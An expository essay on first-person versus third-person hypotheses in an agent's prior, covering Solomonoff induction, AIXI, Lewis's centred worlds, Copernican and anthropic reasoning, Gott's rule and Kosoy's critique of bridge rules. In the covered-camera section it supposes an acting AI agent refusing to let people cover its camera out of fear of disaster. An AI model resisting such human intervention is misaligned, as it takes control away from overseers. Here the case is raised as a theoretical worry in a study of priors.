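# Third-person and first-person hypotheses in an agent's prior, and what the Copernican principle requires

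## Priors, and the two viewpoints a hypothesis can take

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to its hypotheses before considering its evidence. Anyone who reasons from data needs one, because many theories fit any finite body of evidence and the evidence alone cannot rank them. The hypotheses in a prior can take either of two viewpoints. A first-person hypothesis predicts what the agent will observe, given what it does. A third-person hypothesis describes the whole world from outside, without marking any part of it as the agent. The choice matters for the Copernican principle, roughly the idea that an observer should not assume its own position is special, because a first-person hypothesis is centred on the observer.

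### Bayes' rule and description length

What we believe today depends on what we believed yesterday and what we have learnt since. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, follow that chain backwards until there is no day before, and the beliefs at that point are the prior. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data:

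P(H | x) = P(x | H) P(H) / Σᵢ P(x | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of hypothesis H, and P(x | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the data x if H is true. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to one. To make a prediction, an agent can average the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighting each by its current probability, instead of choosing a single hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter call this average the Bayes mixture.

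The rule doesn't fix P(H). Ockham's razor is the old suggestion to prefer the simpler hypothesis. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff made it exact by measuring simplicity in bits. The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing its program by tossing a coin n times. The Solomonoff prior is the simplicity prior over all computable ways of producing a sequence of observations. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives a form of this prior for sequence prediction, which sums 2⁻ⁿ over the minimal programs that make a fixed universal computer print a string beginning with the data, where n is the length of each program. The paper pairs Ockham's razor with a more generous maxim, that a reasoner should keep every hypothesis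 consistent with the observations.

Suppose an agent has seen five 1s in a row and has just three hypotheses, with description lengths made up for the example.

| Hypothesis | Bits | Prior weight | Probability of 11111 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a fair coin | 4 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 11% |
| Always 1 | 6 | 1/64 | 1 | 88% |
| Five 1s, then always 0 | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1 | 1% |

The coin starts with four times the weight of "always 1" but falls behind after five 1s in a row, which a coin is unlikely to produce. The mixture gives the next digit a 93% chance of being 1. The last hypothesis fits the data perfectly but is still 64 times less probable than "always 1", because its prior was six bits lower. When two hypotheses predict the data equally well, the ratio between their probabilities stays where the prior set it until their predictions differ.

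The prior matters less for prediction in the long run. For a deterministic world, Rathmanner and Hutter bound the total probability that the mixture puts on wrong next observations over all time. This total is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If w = 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the hypothesis's description length in bits, the bound is about 0.69n, so it grows in proportion to description length and is about 4.2 for a 6-bit hypothesis. But the bound covers only predictions of observations, so it doesn't help the agent choose between hypotheses that agree on every observation and disagree about the rest of the world.

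A part can also have a longer description than the whole. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, illustrates this with a library of all possible books. A short program prints the entire library, but a program for one particular book has to include enough information to pick it out.

The measure depends on the programming language, but switching from one universal language to another changes any description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. A more serious problem is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior. Arbital defends it as an ideal by comparing it with Claude Shannon's 1950 recipe for perfect chess, which needed unlimited computing power and came 47 years before a machine beat the world champion. The recipe was useless for playing, but it made clear what a chess program should approximate.

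### An agent that acts

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's scheme from an onlooker to an agent. Its hypotheses are environments, which *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes as Turing machines (idealised computers) that read the agent's actions from an input tape and write observations and rewards on an output tape. Environments with shorter programs get exponentially more prior weight. AIXI updates these weights as observations come in and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as an average over all computable environments. The environment's program does not contain the agent, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) likens the environment to something built with a slot for the agent to fit into.

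AIXI's hypotheses are first-person because an environment program's output tape carries only this agent's observations and rewards, even though the program may simulate an entire universe on its working tape. A hypothesis can also contain the agent and still be first-person. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI's environments with "universes" that contain the agent along with its surroundings, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. These universes no longer take the agent's actions as outside input, but the data they have to fit are still one agent's actions and percepts.

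In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the laws of physics by themselves are not a valid hypothesis for an agent like AIXI. Quantum field theory describes fields and particles, but not what she will see when she turns her head two degrees. To connect the two, the agent needs a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where the agent is in the world and translates between world states and the agent's observations and actions.

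### Lewis's gods and the cosmologists' copies

Philosophers came to the distinction by asking what beliefs are about. On a view David Lewis once held, a belief is about a proposition, and a proposition is a set of possible worlds. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to believe that one lives in one of the worlds where it does. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) argued that this leaves some beliefs out, using a case from John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. Every book narrows down which world he lives in, but he cannot learn from the books alone that he is Lingens or that he is standing in aisle five on the sixth floor, however many he reads.

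Lingens can still work out who he is by looking around, if the books convince him that exactly one person in the world is in the situation he perceives and that this person is Lingens. Lewis therefore added a harder case. Two gods inhabit the same world and know every proposition that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every true proposition, the knowledge they lack cannot be knowledge of a proposition. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

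Lewis's example of the two gods is peculiar, because one would expect each god to notice what he is throwing. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from. But the argument needs only that this situation is possible, and it is hard to find a contradiction in it.

Lewis proposed replacing possible worlds with centred worlds and thought that decision theory would remain almost unchanged. A centre is a particular observer at a particular time in a particular possible world, and a self-locating probability is the probability that one occupies a given centre. Some philosophers hold that all genuine content is objective rather than centred, and that apparent counterexamples have some other explanation. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog collection *Posts on: Self Location*, counts Robert Stalnaker among them. Schwarz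 himself thinks the senses deliver little but centred information. He can see that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but not that Wolfgang Schwarz is a metre from a red wall on 22 January 2026, because photoreceptors respond in the same way wherever and whenever light strikes them. This seems right, and it means that a third-person hypothesis, which has no centre, can never be compared directly with the centred evidence.

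Cosmologists arrived at the distinction by considering the size of the universe. *Science in a Very Large Universe* (Srednicki and Hartle, 2009) defines D₀ as all the data human science has recorded, including every available description of every leaf. The probability that D₀ occurs in any given place in the observable universe is extremely small. But in the very large or infinite universes that cosmologists now consider, D₀ is often nearly certain to occur in many other places, and the surroundings of these copies may differ in ways not recorded in D₀.

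Srednicki and Hartle therefore separated two sorts of probability. Third-person probabilities are for features of the universe, such as whether it is the same in all directions or how many copies of D₀ it contains. First-person probabilities are for what we ourselves will observe. A theory in their sense is a quantum state for the universe together with its dynamics. It yields third-person probabilities and contains no term for "us", so first-person predictions require adding a probability distribution over the copies. In a small universe with a single copy of D₀ the two sorts of probability agree, which may be why physics went so long without separate names for them. Hartle and Hertog (2015) mention in *The Observer Strikes Back* that in most of their earlier work in cosmology they called third-person probabilities "bottom-up" and first-person ones "top-down".

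The copies make a stronger case than the gods. Nothing in the gods' world is duplicated, so a god could learn which god he is from a single observation that he recognised as his own. An observer whose entire data recur elsewhere cannot learn which copy he is by looking around until the copies' surroundings differ visibly. This is the case that matters for a prior, because Bayes' rule works through evidence, and evidence that all the copies share cannot favour one copy over another.

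### A ring of 1,024 cells

A small example world is a ring of 1,024 cells, each black or white, numbered 0 to 1,023 from left to right. At every tick, all the cells update together by the same local rule, which determines a cell's next colour from its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules and naming one takes 8 bits. Naming a cell takes 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The starting pattern is treated as given, so it adds nothing to any description length.

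The agent sees the same cell at every tick and counts the ticks from 0. It only watches, so its hypotheses don't include actions. It isn't made of cells, so the toy model avoids the hard question of how to recognise an observer in a physical world. In Lewis's terms, a rule (with the free starting pattern) picks out a possible world, and adding a cell and a tick picks out a centre.

Suppose cell 0 starts black and all the others start white. One third-person hypothesis about this world is that every cell takes the colour its left-hand neighbour had one tick earlier. If it is true, the black spot moves round the ring one cell per tick and returns to cell 0 after 1,024 ticks. The hypothesis takes 8 bits, so its weight is 1/256, and it determines the colour of every cell at every tick.

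An example of a first-person hypothesis is "I will see black at tick 300 and every 1,024 ticks after that, and white at every other tick." It doesn't mention the ring, neighbours or a rule. The agent can check it directly against what it sees, and if the black spot does travel as described, the hypothesis is true only for an agent at cell 300.

Suppose the agent is certain of the third-person hypothesis and has seen white at each of the first hundred ticks, 0 to 99. It cannot be at any of cells 0 to 99, since the spot has passed through them. The other 924 cells have all shown the same hundred whites. At tick 100 one of them will turn black and 923 will stay white. The agent knows the whole history of the ring, past and future, but cannot work out whether it will see black next. To do that, it would need odds over the 924 cells, which the rule does not supply.

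The agent's ignorance here is temporary, because the tick at which black first appears is the number of its cell. It eventually identifies its cell the way Lingens finds his location, by combining a complete description with an observation of its surroundings. If the starting pattern alternated black and white cells, the agent could never do this. Every cell would flicker forever, 512 of them in step, and no observation could distinguish the agent's cell from the 511 that match it. This wouldn't make its predictions any worse, because the 512 cells share a future as well as a past.

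## What the Copernican principle asks of a prior

In the ring of alternating black and white cells, the agent cannot determine from any observation which of 512 matching cells it sees. People use the name "Copernican principle" for three different claims. Arguing that each cell gets probability 1/512 because no cell is special treats one of these claims as if it were another.

- Impartial laws: the laws of nature mention no special place and no special observer.
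- Equal odds: positions that the agent cannot tell apart get the same probability.
- Typicality: the agent may reason as if it were a random member of some wider class, which includes observers it can tell apart from itself.

### Why the three claims come apart

Laws that are the same everywhere do not entail equal odds over an agent's possible locations. An agent could know that every cell in the ring follows the same rule and still think itself twice as likely to be at cell 0 as at any other matching cell. It might even have a reason, since 0 is shorter to write than 678. The rule determines only the colours of the cells, so it is consistent with any odds the agent assigns to being at each one.

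Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, uses a prison to show that the odds can change while the layout of the world stays the same. The prison has two full cellblocks, one with two cells and one with six, each numbered from 1. A prisoner who learns only that their own cell is number 2 has no reason to favour either cell with that number, and so gives the small block a probability of 1/2. If instead a warden picks a block at random, then a random prisoner in it, and finds that this prisoner's cell is number 2, the small block has a probability of 3/4, because the warden was three times as likely to land on cell 2 there. A description of the prison is therefore not enough to determine the odds without an assumption about how the prisoner was selected. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, points out that the same problem arises with marbles whenever nobody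 specifies how someone came to hold a marble.

Equal odds do not entail typicality either. Burock quotes an example from the philosopher John Leslie in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 others receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald and no idea which century it is, equal odds give a probability of 5,000/5,003 that it is the later one. Now suppose you have always known that you live in the earlier century, and you wonder whether the later round will go ahead. Equal odds do not apply, because you could not mistake your position for that of anyone in the later group. Typicality still applies, in effect treating you as if you had once not known the century. If the later round goes ahead, only 3 in 5,003 recipients are in your century, and if it does not, all of them are. Being in the earlier century therefore multiplies the odds of cancellation by about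 1,668. The Doomsday argument about humanity's future has the same structure.

How far typicality goes beyond equal odds depends on the reference class, the set of observers you reason as if you were drawn from. Lacki (2021) notes in *The Noonday Argument* that this class could be as narrow as people exactly identical to you or as wide as all sentient beings, and that there is no agreement on which to use. Typicality amounts to equal odds when the class includes only your exact duplicates, but when it includes all sentient beings, it penalises every theory on which most observers are unlike you, in proportion to their number. Lacki argues that this leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only being in the world. That would be an odd result for a Copernican principle, and it seems a good reason to distrust the widest classes.

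### From the moving Earth to the anthropic principle

Part of Copernicus's reasoning was that observers cannot tell from apparent motion alone whether they are the ones moving. *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles* (Roush, 2003) draws attention to his example of voyagers on a calm sea, to whom the ship seems still and everything outside it seems to move. Likewise, the heavens would appear to turn whether they or the Earth moved. In the older picture of the universe, the centre was the location of hell, not a place of honour.

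Cosmologists later turned the denial of a central position into a claim about the whole universe. Edwin Hubble saw about the same number of galaxies receding in every direction, as if ours were at the centre of a great explosion. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott recounts in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that scientists concluded instead that the universe must look this way from every galaxy. *Privileged, Typical, or not even that?* (2006) distinguishes the Copernican principle, which denies that we occupy a privileged position, from the cosmological principle, which holds that our observations would be roughly the same from any other place. The cosmological principle is a claim about what the world contains, and impartial laws don't guarantee it. For example, a ring of cells with a single black spot has an impartial rule but doesn't look the same from every cell. Roush finds the inference from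 evidence like Hubble's good for the part of the universe we observe but much more speculative for the rest. Perović (2025), in *The Copernican Principle and Evidence in Modern Cosmology*, counts the Copernican principle among the foundations of cosmological models that the evidence leaves underdetermined.

In 1974 the cosmologist Brandon Carter objected that his colleagues had extended a valuable lesson into the dogma that our situation cannot be privileged in any sense. Observers need suitable temperatures and chemistry, which do not exist everywhere or at all times, so our situation is "inevitably privileged to some extent". Carter's anthropic principle holds that the conditions we need to exist as observers must restrict what we can expect to observe.

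The standard example, which predates the principle, began in 1937, when the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that several very large numbers, built from the constants of physics and the age of the universe, were all roughly powers of 10⁴⁰. He proposed that a law connected them at all times, which meant that constants such as the strength of gravity had to change as the universe aged. Robert Dicke replied in 1961 that physicists can exist only during part of the universe's history, so its present age is not a random sample from all its ages. Physicists need carbon, which comes from stars that have already died, and warmth, which comes from stars that are still burning. Whenever both conditions are met, one of Dirac's coincidences holds whether or not his law is true. Dicke therefore showed that this coincidence was no evidence for the law, though he did not refute the law itself.

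Carter presented his anthropic principle as a limit on Copernicanism, but Roush argues that it is an instance of Copernicanism. Copernicus and Dicke both discovered that the observer's situation would have produced the same evidence even if the favoured hypothesis were false. To discover this, they had to think about the observer both in the first person, by asking what we would see, and in the third person, as an object in the world. Roush would call our position unrepresentative instead of privileged, and warns against sliding from "we are not special" to "we are average" and then to "we are representative". These steps lead from impartial laws to typicality, and neither is supported by an argument. Roush also corrects Carter's "must" to "may", since telescopes show us eras in which we could not have lived.

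Carter's point implies that a prior should spread its odds over the positions an agent could occupy, not over all of space. It is less clear which positions these are. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, find Carter's phrase "our presence as observers" ambiguous, because current physical theories have no term for an observer and so can't determine what the presence of one requires. If the phrase meant the presence of Joe, a 24-year-old from Cambridge, the requirements would include his grandparents having met, which is irrelevant to cosmology. Azhar and Linnemann replace the observer with something the theory can describe and from which observers might arise. They find that Carter's estimate of the universe's age, about ten billion years, depends only on the presence of heavy elements and sufficiently energetic stars. This replacement is enough for an order-of-magnitude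 estimate, but not for spreading odds over observers, because the presence of stars and heavy elements doesn't determine how many observers there are or where they are.

### Gott's forecast from a single age

Gott applied typicality to moments in time, and thought Copernican reasoning worked as well for time as for space. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that since nothing was special about the timing of his visit, he was seeing the Wall at a random point in its life. *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019) holds that Copernican reasoning works very well for averages over space, because a large enough volume represents the whole, but may mislead about distributions in time.

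Let t_p be how long something has lasted and t_f how long it will go on. The fraction of its life already over is f = t_p / (t_p + t_f). If the moment of observation is random, f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 95% chance of falling between 1/40 and 39/40. At f = 1/40, one part in 40 is over and 39 are to come, so t_f = 39 t_p. At f = 39/40 it is the other way round, and t_f = t_p / 39. With 95% probability, then,

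t_p / 39 < t_f < 39 t_p

By the same reasoning, the chance that something's remaining lifetime is at least Y times its current age is 1/(1 + Y).

For the Wall, the 95% interval runs from 75 days to 312 years. Gott told a friend at the time that there was a 50% chance the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, which corresponds to f between 1/4 and 3/4. The Wall came down 20 years later. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that one is a random intelligent observer and derived a total lifespan for our species of between 0.2 million and 8 million years.

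In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) reports a test of the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day the 1993 paper came out. The 95% interval had proved right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case still open. This success rate of almost exactly 95% is for the whole group, and it doesn't show that each leader's interval was a sensible forecast for that leader.

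One problem is that a random f supports other intervals just as well. Lacki's parable of the "Noonday argument" excludes the middle of a lifetime instead of its ends, since there is a 95% chance that f is not between 47.5% and 52.5%. Applied to the Wall, this gives 95% confidence that it would not come down between about 7.2 and 8.8 years after Gott's visit, and places no limit on how long it might stand. The Copernican principle doesn't justify excluding the ends rather than the middle.

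The physicist Carlton Caves raised a deeper objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that f is random for something whose age one doesn't know, but denies that it stays random once one learns the age. For example, if every wall is known to stand for exactly 30 years, f is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random visitor, but a visitor who learns that the wall is eight years old knows it has 22 left.

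Burock's bus stop example shows what happens when the lifespan is uncertain. Gaps between buses last 8 or 16 minutes, equally often. A passenger who arrives at a random time is twice as likely to land in a long gap as in a short one, so the average wait is 6⅔ minutes, which is more than half the average gap (6 minutes). Suppose a display shows that the last bus left one minute ago. A passenger in a short gap is twice as likely to arrive one minute after a bus as a passenger in a long gap, which cancels the bias towards long gaps. The next bus is therefore equally likely to come in 7 minutes or in 15. Gott's rule would give it an even chance of coming within one minute.

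In general, Caves shows, learning the age of something just rules out the lifespans it has already exceeded. If Π(t) is the prior probability that a thing of this kind lasts at least a time t, then

P(t_f ≥ Y t_p, given t_p) = Π((1 + Y) t_p) / Π(t_p)

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t, so that lasting twice as long is always half as likely. The prior density over total duration T must then fall as 1/T². Neither impartial laws nor the randomness of the visit requires that.

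In 1999 Caves offered to bet against Gott's rule. He listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered to wager $1,000 on each of the six over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered Gott two-to-one odds. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008. Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog or to the whole sample, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. This is a fair objection, but we can tell that an eleven-year-old dog is old only because we know how long dogs live. We should then use that knowledge instead of the rule, as Gott himself recommends.

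The dispute then narrows to cases where nobody has such knowledge. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park of alien geysers, one of which has been shooting for minutes and another for years. They think it reasonable to expect the older one to go on for longer. Their version of Gott's argument starts from a prior proportional to 1/T and multiplies it by the 1/T chance of arriving at any particular moment, which gives the same 1/T² that Caves requires. They think the strongest defence of the 1/T prior is that no other prior gives predictions independent of both the date and the unit of time. Caves agrees that Gott's rule is the best bet for something with no identifiable time scale. Monton and Roush (2001) called Gott's reasoning self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, but by 2005 Monton thought it mostly right.

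The two sides therefore agree that the forecast depends on a prior over durations. A simplicity prior is close to 1/T, because most whole numbers near T take slightly more than log₂ T bits to write down. An agent that has this prior and assumes typicality would forecast much as Gott does. Without assuming typicality, the same agent would only rule out the durations already exceeded, and would expect a much longer future.

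### Impartial laws as evidence about the prior

Eigil Rischel argues that impartial laws are evidence about which prior to use, though they don't determine the odds. Rischel compares AIXI's prior with one that treats the whole world, including the agent, as a simple program and keeps only worlds complicated enough to contain observers. Rischel calls the AIXI view solipsism because it gives the agent's existence a special role.

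Rischel argues that two facts are startling coincidences under the self-centred prior. First, the laws of physics favour no frame of reference, so the program must simulate laws that ignore the agent and then use complicated parameters to specify the agent's point of view. Second, when the agent examines the world, it finds a brain that seems to contain a copy of its own mind, although this prior placed the mind outside the world. Rischel adds that an agent with a self-centred prior should expect a largely empty universe, since physics takes tens or hundreds of bits to specify. A universe with at least one observer probably needs about that many bits anyway.

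We can measure such coincidences by treating the two priors as rival hypotheses and comparing the probabilities they give to what we see. In the ring, suppose a self-centred language can refer to the agent's own cell as "here" without using any bits. The 256 rules that treat all cells alike take 8 bits each, so their weights add up to 1. Using one rule "here" and a different one everywhere else takes 16 bits, and the 65,280 such pairs have weights that add up to 0.996. Before looking, the agent should therefore give impartial laws a probability of about one half. If the rival prior allows only impartial laws, discovering them only doubles the odds in its favour. Real laws might have singled out the agent in many independent ways, and ten of them would raise the factor to about a thousand. But the count depends on the language, and the factor shrinks if the rival prior also allows laws that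 favour some particular place.

The argument from an empty universe looks far stronger, but its strength depends on how one treats one's own existence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that our physics takes 300 bits to specify, and that worlds with observers hold 2⁻²⁹⁰ of the total weight. Locating the agent takes about the same number of bits on both priors, so it cancels. Both priors then give our physics a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰, but discarding the worlds without observers raises its weight on the world-first prior to 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The world-first prior's whole advantage, a factor of 2²⁹⁰, comes from this step. If the agent's existence counts as evidence, the advantage vanishes, because that evidence had a probability of only 2⁻²⁹⁰ on the world-first prior and was certain on the self-centred one. One can reply that existence should count as background, because no agent could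 have discovered that it didn't exist, and it is hard to see what would settle the question.

The brain is the better evidence. Suppose a scan of it, taken before each of 20 yes-or-no choices, correctly predicts what the agent will do. If the agent's mind had no connection with the brain, the chance of this would be 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and it would halve with every further choice. The comparison is rough because AIXI gives no probabilities to its own actions, but a prior that leaves the agent out offers no reason to expect the match. The match would be no coincidence in the first-person universes of Meulemans and colleagues, which include the agent, so hypotheses don't have to be third-person.

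## Writing hypotheses from the agent's own viewpoint

An agent that finds a copy of its mind in a brain has a reason to include itself in its hypotheses, but no reason to write them in the third person. There is a good case for keeping them in the first person, because an agent's evidence consists of its own observations, which are exactly what a first-person hypothesis predicts. A third-person rule for the ring of 1,024 cells predicts none of those observations until someone also specifies the agent's cell.

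First-person hypotheses also spare the agent a decision about who it is. A third-person theory needs odds over all the cells that fit the data, and people disagree about how to set them. A first-person prior has no separate step for this. The programming language sets the odds instead, which is convenient but hardly justifies them. In most languages 512 has a shorter description than 678, because it is a power of two, so a simplicity prior will favour "first black at tick 512" over "first black at tick 678".

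### The bounded-loss result

The main argument for a first-person prior is a guarantee about its predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states the guarantee in terms of log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to what happened loses −log₂ p bits, so it loses one bit if p was 50%, two if p was 25%, and none if p was 100%. Over a sequence x, the losses add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to x.

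The mixture's probability for x is a sum with one term for each predictor. The term for predictor i is wᵢ μᵢ(x), where wᵢ is its prior weight and μᵢ(x) is the probability it gave to x. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/wᵢ)

The mixture gives an n-bit predictor weight 2⁻ⁿ, so it loses at most n bits more than that predictor, however long the sequence. In the ring, a rule and a cell together take 18 bits. The correct pair predicts every observation without loss, so the mixture loses at most 18 bits in total, which is the loss from guessing 18 tosses of a fair coin.

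The bound holds for every sequence, even one that no computer could have produced, and it doesn't require any of the predictors to be right, whereas Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on wrong predictions assumed that one of the hypotheses was true. It also holds whatever ideas the rival predictors are based on. A physicist may reason in the third person about quantum fields and the odds of being one observer or another, but she ends up with probabilities for what she will see next. If a computer could carry out her method, the Solomonoff mixture includes it and predicts as well as it does, up to a constant. So no computable third-person method can have a lasting advantage in predicting observations.

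Sterkenburg doubts that this amounts to a universal method of prediction. No computable predictor can have such a guarantee against all computable rivals, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. A short program can run any computable predictor and always print a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step, while a rival that contains the same program loses nothing. The Solomonoff predictor avoids this problem only because no computer can run it, and any computable approximation lacks the guarantee.

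Sterkenburg is also sceptical about the role of Ockham's razor. The proof needs only that every predictor has some positive weight, so a prior that favoured complicated programs would have the same kind of guarantee, with different constants. The choice of universal language also matters, because the ratio between the probabilities that two Solomonoff priors give a particular finite sequence can be anything.

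### The cost of the bridge rule

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) begin their case against agents like AIXI with the bridge rule, which locates the agent and translates between physics and the agent's observations and actions. They suspect that this rule takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics do.

They see this as a sign that the agent is misusing Ockham's razor. We prefer simple hypotheses because we expect the world to follow simple laws, but laws plus a bridge rule are not simple. Connecting the agent's observations to a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as connecting them to a robot's camera. So before it has any data, the agent considers being a clump of dust about as plausible as being a robot.

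One reply is that the bits hardly matter, because the agent pays for them only once. If the laws and the bridge rule take 1,000 bits, the bounded-loss result limits the lifetime cost of not knowing them in advance to 1,000 bits. An agent that gives even odds to every pixel of a black-and-white image 32 pixels square loses 1,024 bits on that one image. And since the guarantee doesn't depend on simplicity, it holds whether or not the world looks simple from the agent's position. Nor does a third-person hypothesis obviously save anything. In the ring, the agent must learn the 10 bits that name its cell before it can predict everything it will see, whichever viewpoint it starts from. (Kosoy and Appel hope to avoid this cost by finding the agent through the computations that a world runs.)

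Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learning can get harder much faster than description length grows. Their first example is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its regret is how much less it earns than it would have on the best machine. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. For this method, Kosoy and Appel cite a bound by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy under which, they say, the time to reach a given level of regret grows as the square of the prior's entropy. Entropy here is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify the true hypothesis, so twice as many bits would mean four times as long. This is weak evidence, because an upper bound on regret doesn't show that learning takes that long.

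The paper's second example is better. An agent has to enter an n-digit password and gets a reward only if the whole password is right. If it is wrong, the agent can try again. There are 10ⁿ possible passwords, so specifying one takes about 3.3n bits.

| Digits | Bits in the password | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | about 50 |
| 4 | 13.3 | about 5,000 |
| 8 | 26.6 | about 50 million |

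The bounded-loss result still holds even though the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of bits. Suppose the agent starts by giving every n-digit password equal probability and never repeats a guess. At the start, each try has probability 1/10ⁿ of being the successful one, so the agent's total log loss is log₂ 10ⁿ, or about 3.3n bits, no matter when it succeeds. With four digits, the agent may go thousands of tries without reward and still lose only 13.3 bits in total, because it correctly expects almost every guess to fail.

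So a bound on prediction loss does not bound lost reward, and the reply that prediction loss is bounded is weaker for agents that act than for those that only observe. Still, bridge rules need not be as hard to learn as passwords. A wrong password reveals almost nothing about the right one, whereas every camera image gives some information about where the camera is and how it works. An agent that reasoned in the third person would also find the password just as hard to learn. When Kosoy and Appel published their proposal, they had not yet proved that it learns faster.

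They also point out that wrong predictions can be rare but important. The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. In the ring, all 18 bits of loss could come from a single observation, to which the mixture had given a chance of 1 in 262,144. If the agent's survival depended on that observation, excellent predictions on every other day would be little help.

### The covered camera

When someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, every pixel turns black. This event is very easy to describe from the robot's viewpoint but complicated to describe in terms of physics, since the description has to pick out one camera and one towel among all the matter in the universe. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy imagined an AI considering the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, after which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism,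 changes. A scientist would dismiss this hypothesis at once, but for a first-person agent it is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, because "all my pixels are black" takes few bits. Kosoy and Appel object that "throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics", and conclude that such agents will be very unsure what follows any event that is simple from their own viewpoint.

The ring shows how large the effect is. Let cells 0 to 11 start black and the rest white, and let every cell copy its left-hand neighbour. The block of black cells moves to the right, and an agent at cell 300 sees black at the twelve ticks from 289 to 300. Now suppose there is an exception. After ten black ticks in a row, the rule changes and every cell turns white. Let the exception take e = 12 bits, four to describe the ten black ticks and eight to name the new rule. There are three ways to write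 the exception.

| Exception | Extra bits | Weight relative to no exception | At tick 298 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After I see ten black ticks, all cells turn white | 12 | 1/4,096 | still fits |
| After cell 300 shows ten black ticks, all cells turn white | 22 | 1/4,194,304 | still fits |
| After any cell shows ten black ticks, all cells turn white | 12 | 1/4,096 | refuted |

The first-person version needs no extra bits to refer to the agent's observations, because they are the program's own output. A third-person law has to specify the cell, which takes 10 more bits and makes the hypothesis 1,024 times less probable. A law that applies to every cell doesn't have to specify one, but the agent's data refute it. Cells 9, 10 and 11 had each been black for ten ticks by tick 9, so the whole ring would have turned white at tick 10 and the agent would never have seen black.

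Each first-person exception takes 12 bits and has a weight of only 1/4,096, but there are 255 of them, one for each rule the original could change to. Together they have about 6% of the probability after ten black ticks, compared with about 0.006% if the agent has to name the cell. The third-person agent also gives a change triggered by its own cell the same weight as one triggered by cell 301, so it has no more reason to worry about its own camera than about anyone else's. In the real universe, naming a camera would take far more than 10 bits, so the gap between the first-person and third-person probabilities would be far wider.

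A defender of first-person priors can answer that the agent will learn. If the agent doubts that tick 299 will be normal and nothing odd happens, it loses less than a tenth of a bit, and a robot whose camera goes dark every night will soon stop worrying about it. The robot will have new doubts at the first complete silence, or when its clock first reaches a million, but the bounded-loss result limits the total loss from all of them. This reply seems to me sufficient for an agent that only observes. But an agent that acts may refuse to let anyone cover its camera because of a 6% chance of disaster, and then it never learns whether covering the camera is safe. As Kosoy and Filan agreed in the interview, experience cannot falsify predictions about actions that the agent doesn't take.

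The third-person advantage, a factor of 1,024, also requires the prior to weight the law before the agent's location is specified. A complete hypothesis contains a law and a bridge rule, and the bridge rule already specifies the agent's cell. If one program contains both, the law can reuse that specification with almost no extra bits, and the exception again adds about 12 bits.

### Origins and simulations

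Evolution explains why we exist, and Kosoy and Appel count this in its favour. They argue that a first-person agent treats its own existence as an axiom, so it has no reason to favour evolution for explaining it. They think this matters in practice because evolution also predicts that using a lot of antibiotics will lead bacteria to develop resistance. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent can't make sense of questions about what happened before it existed.

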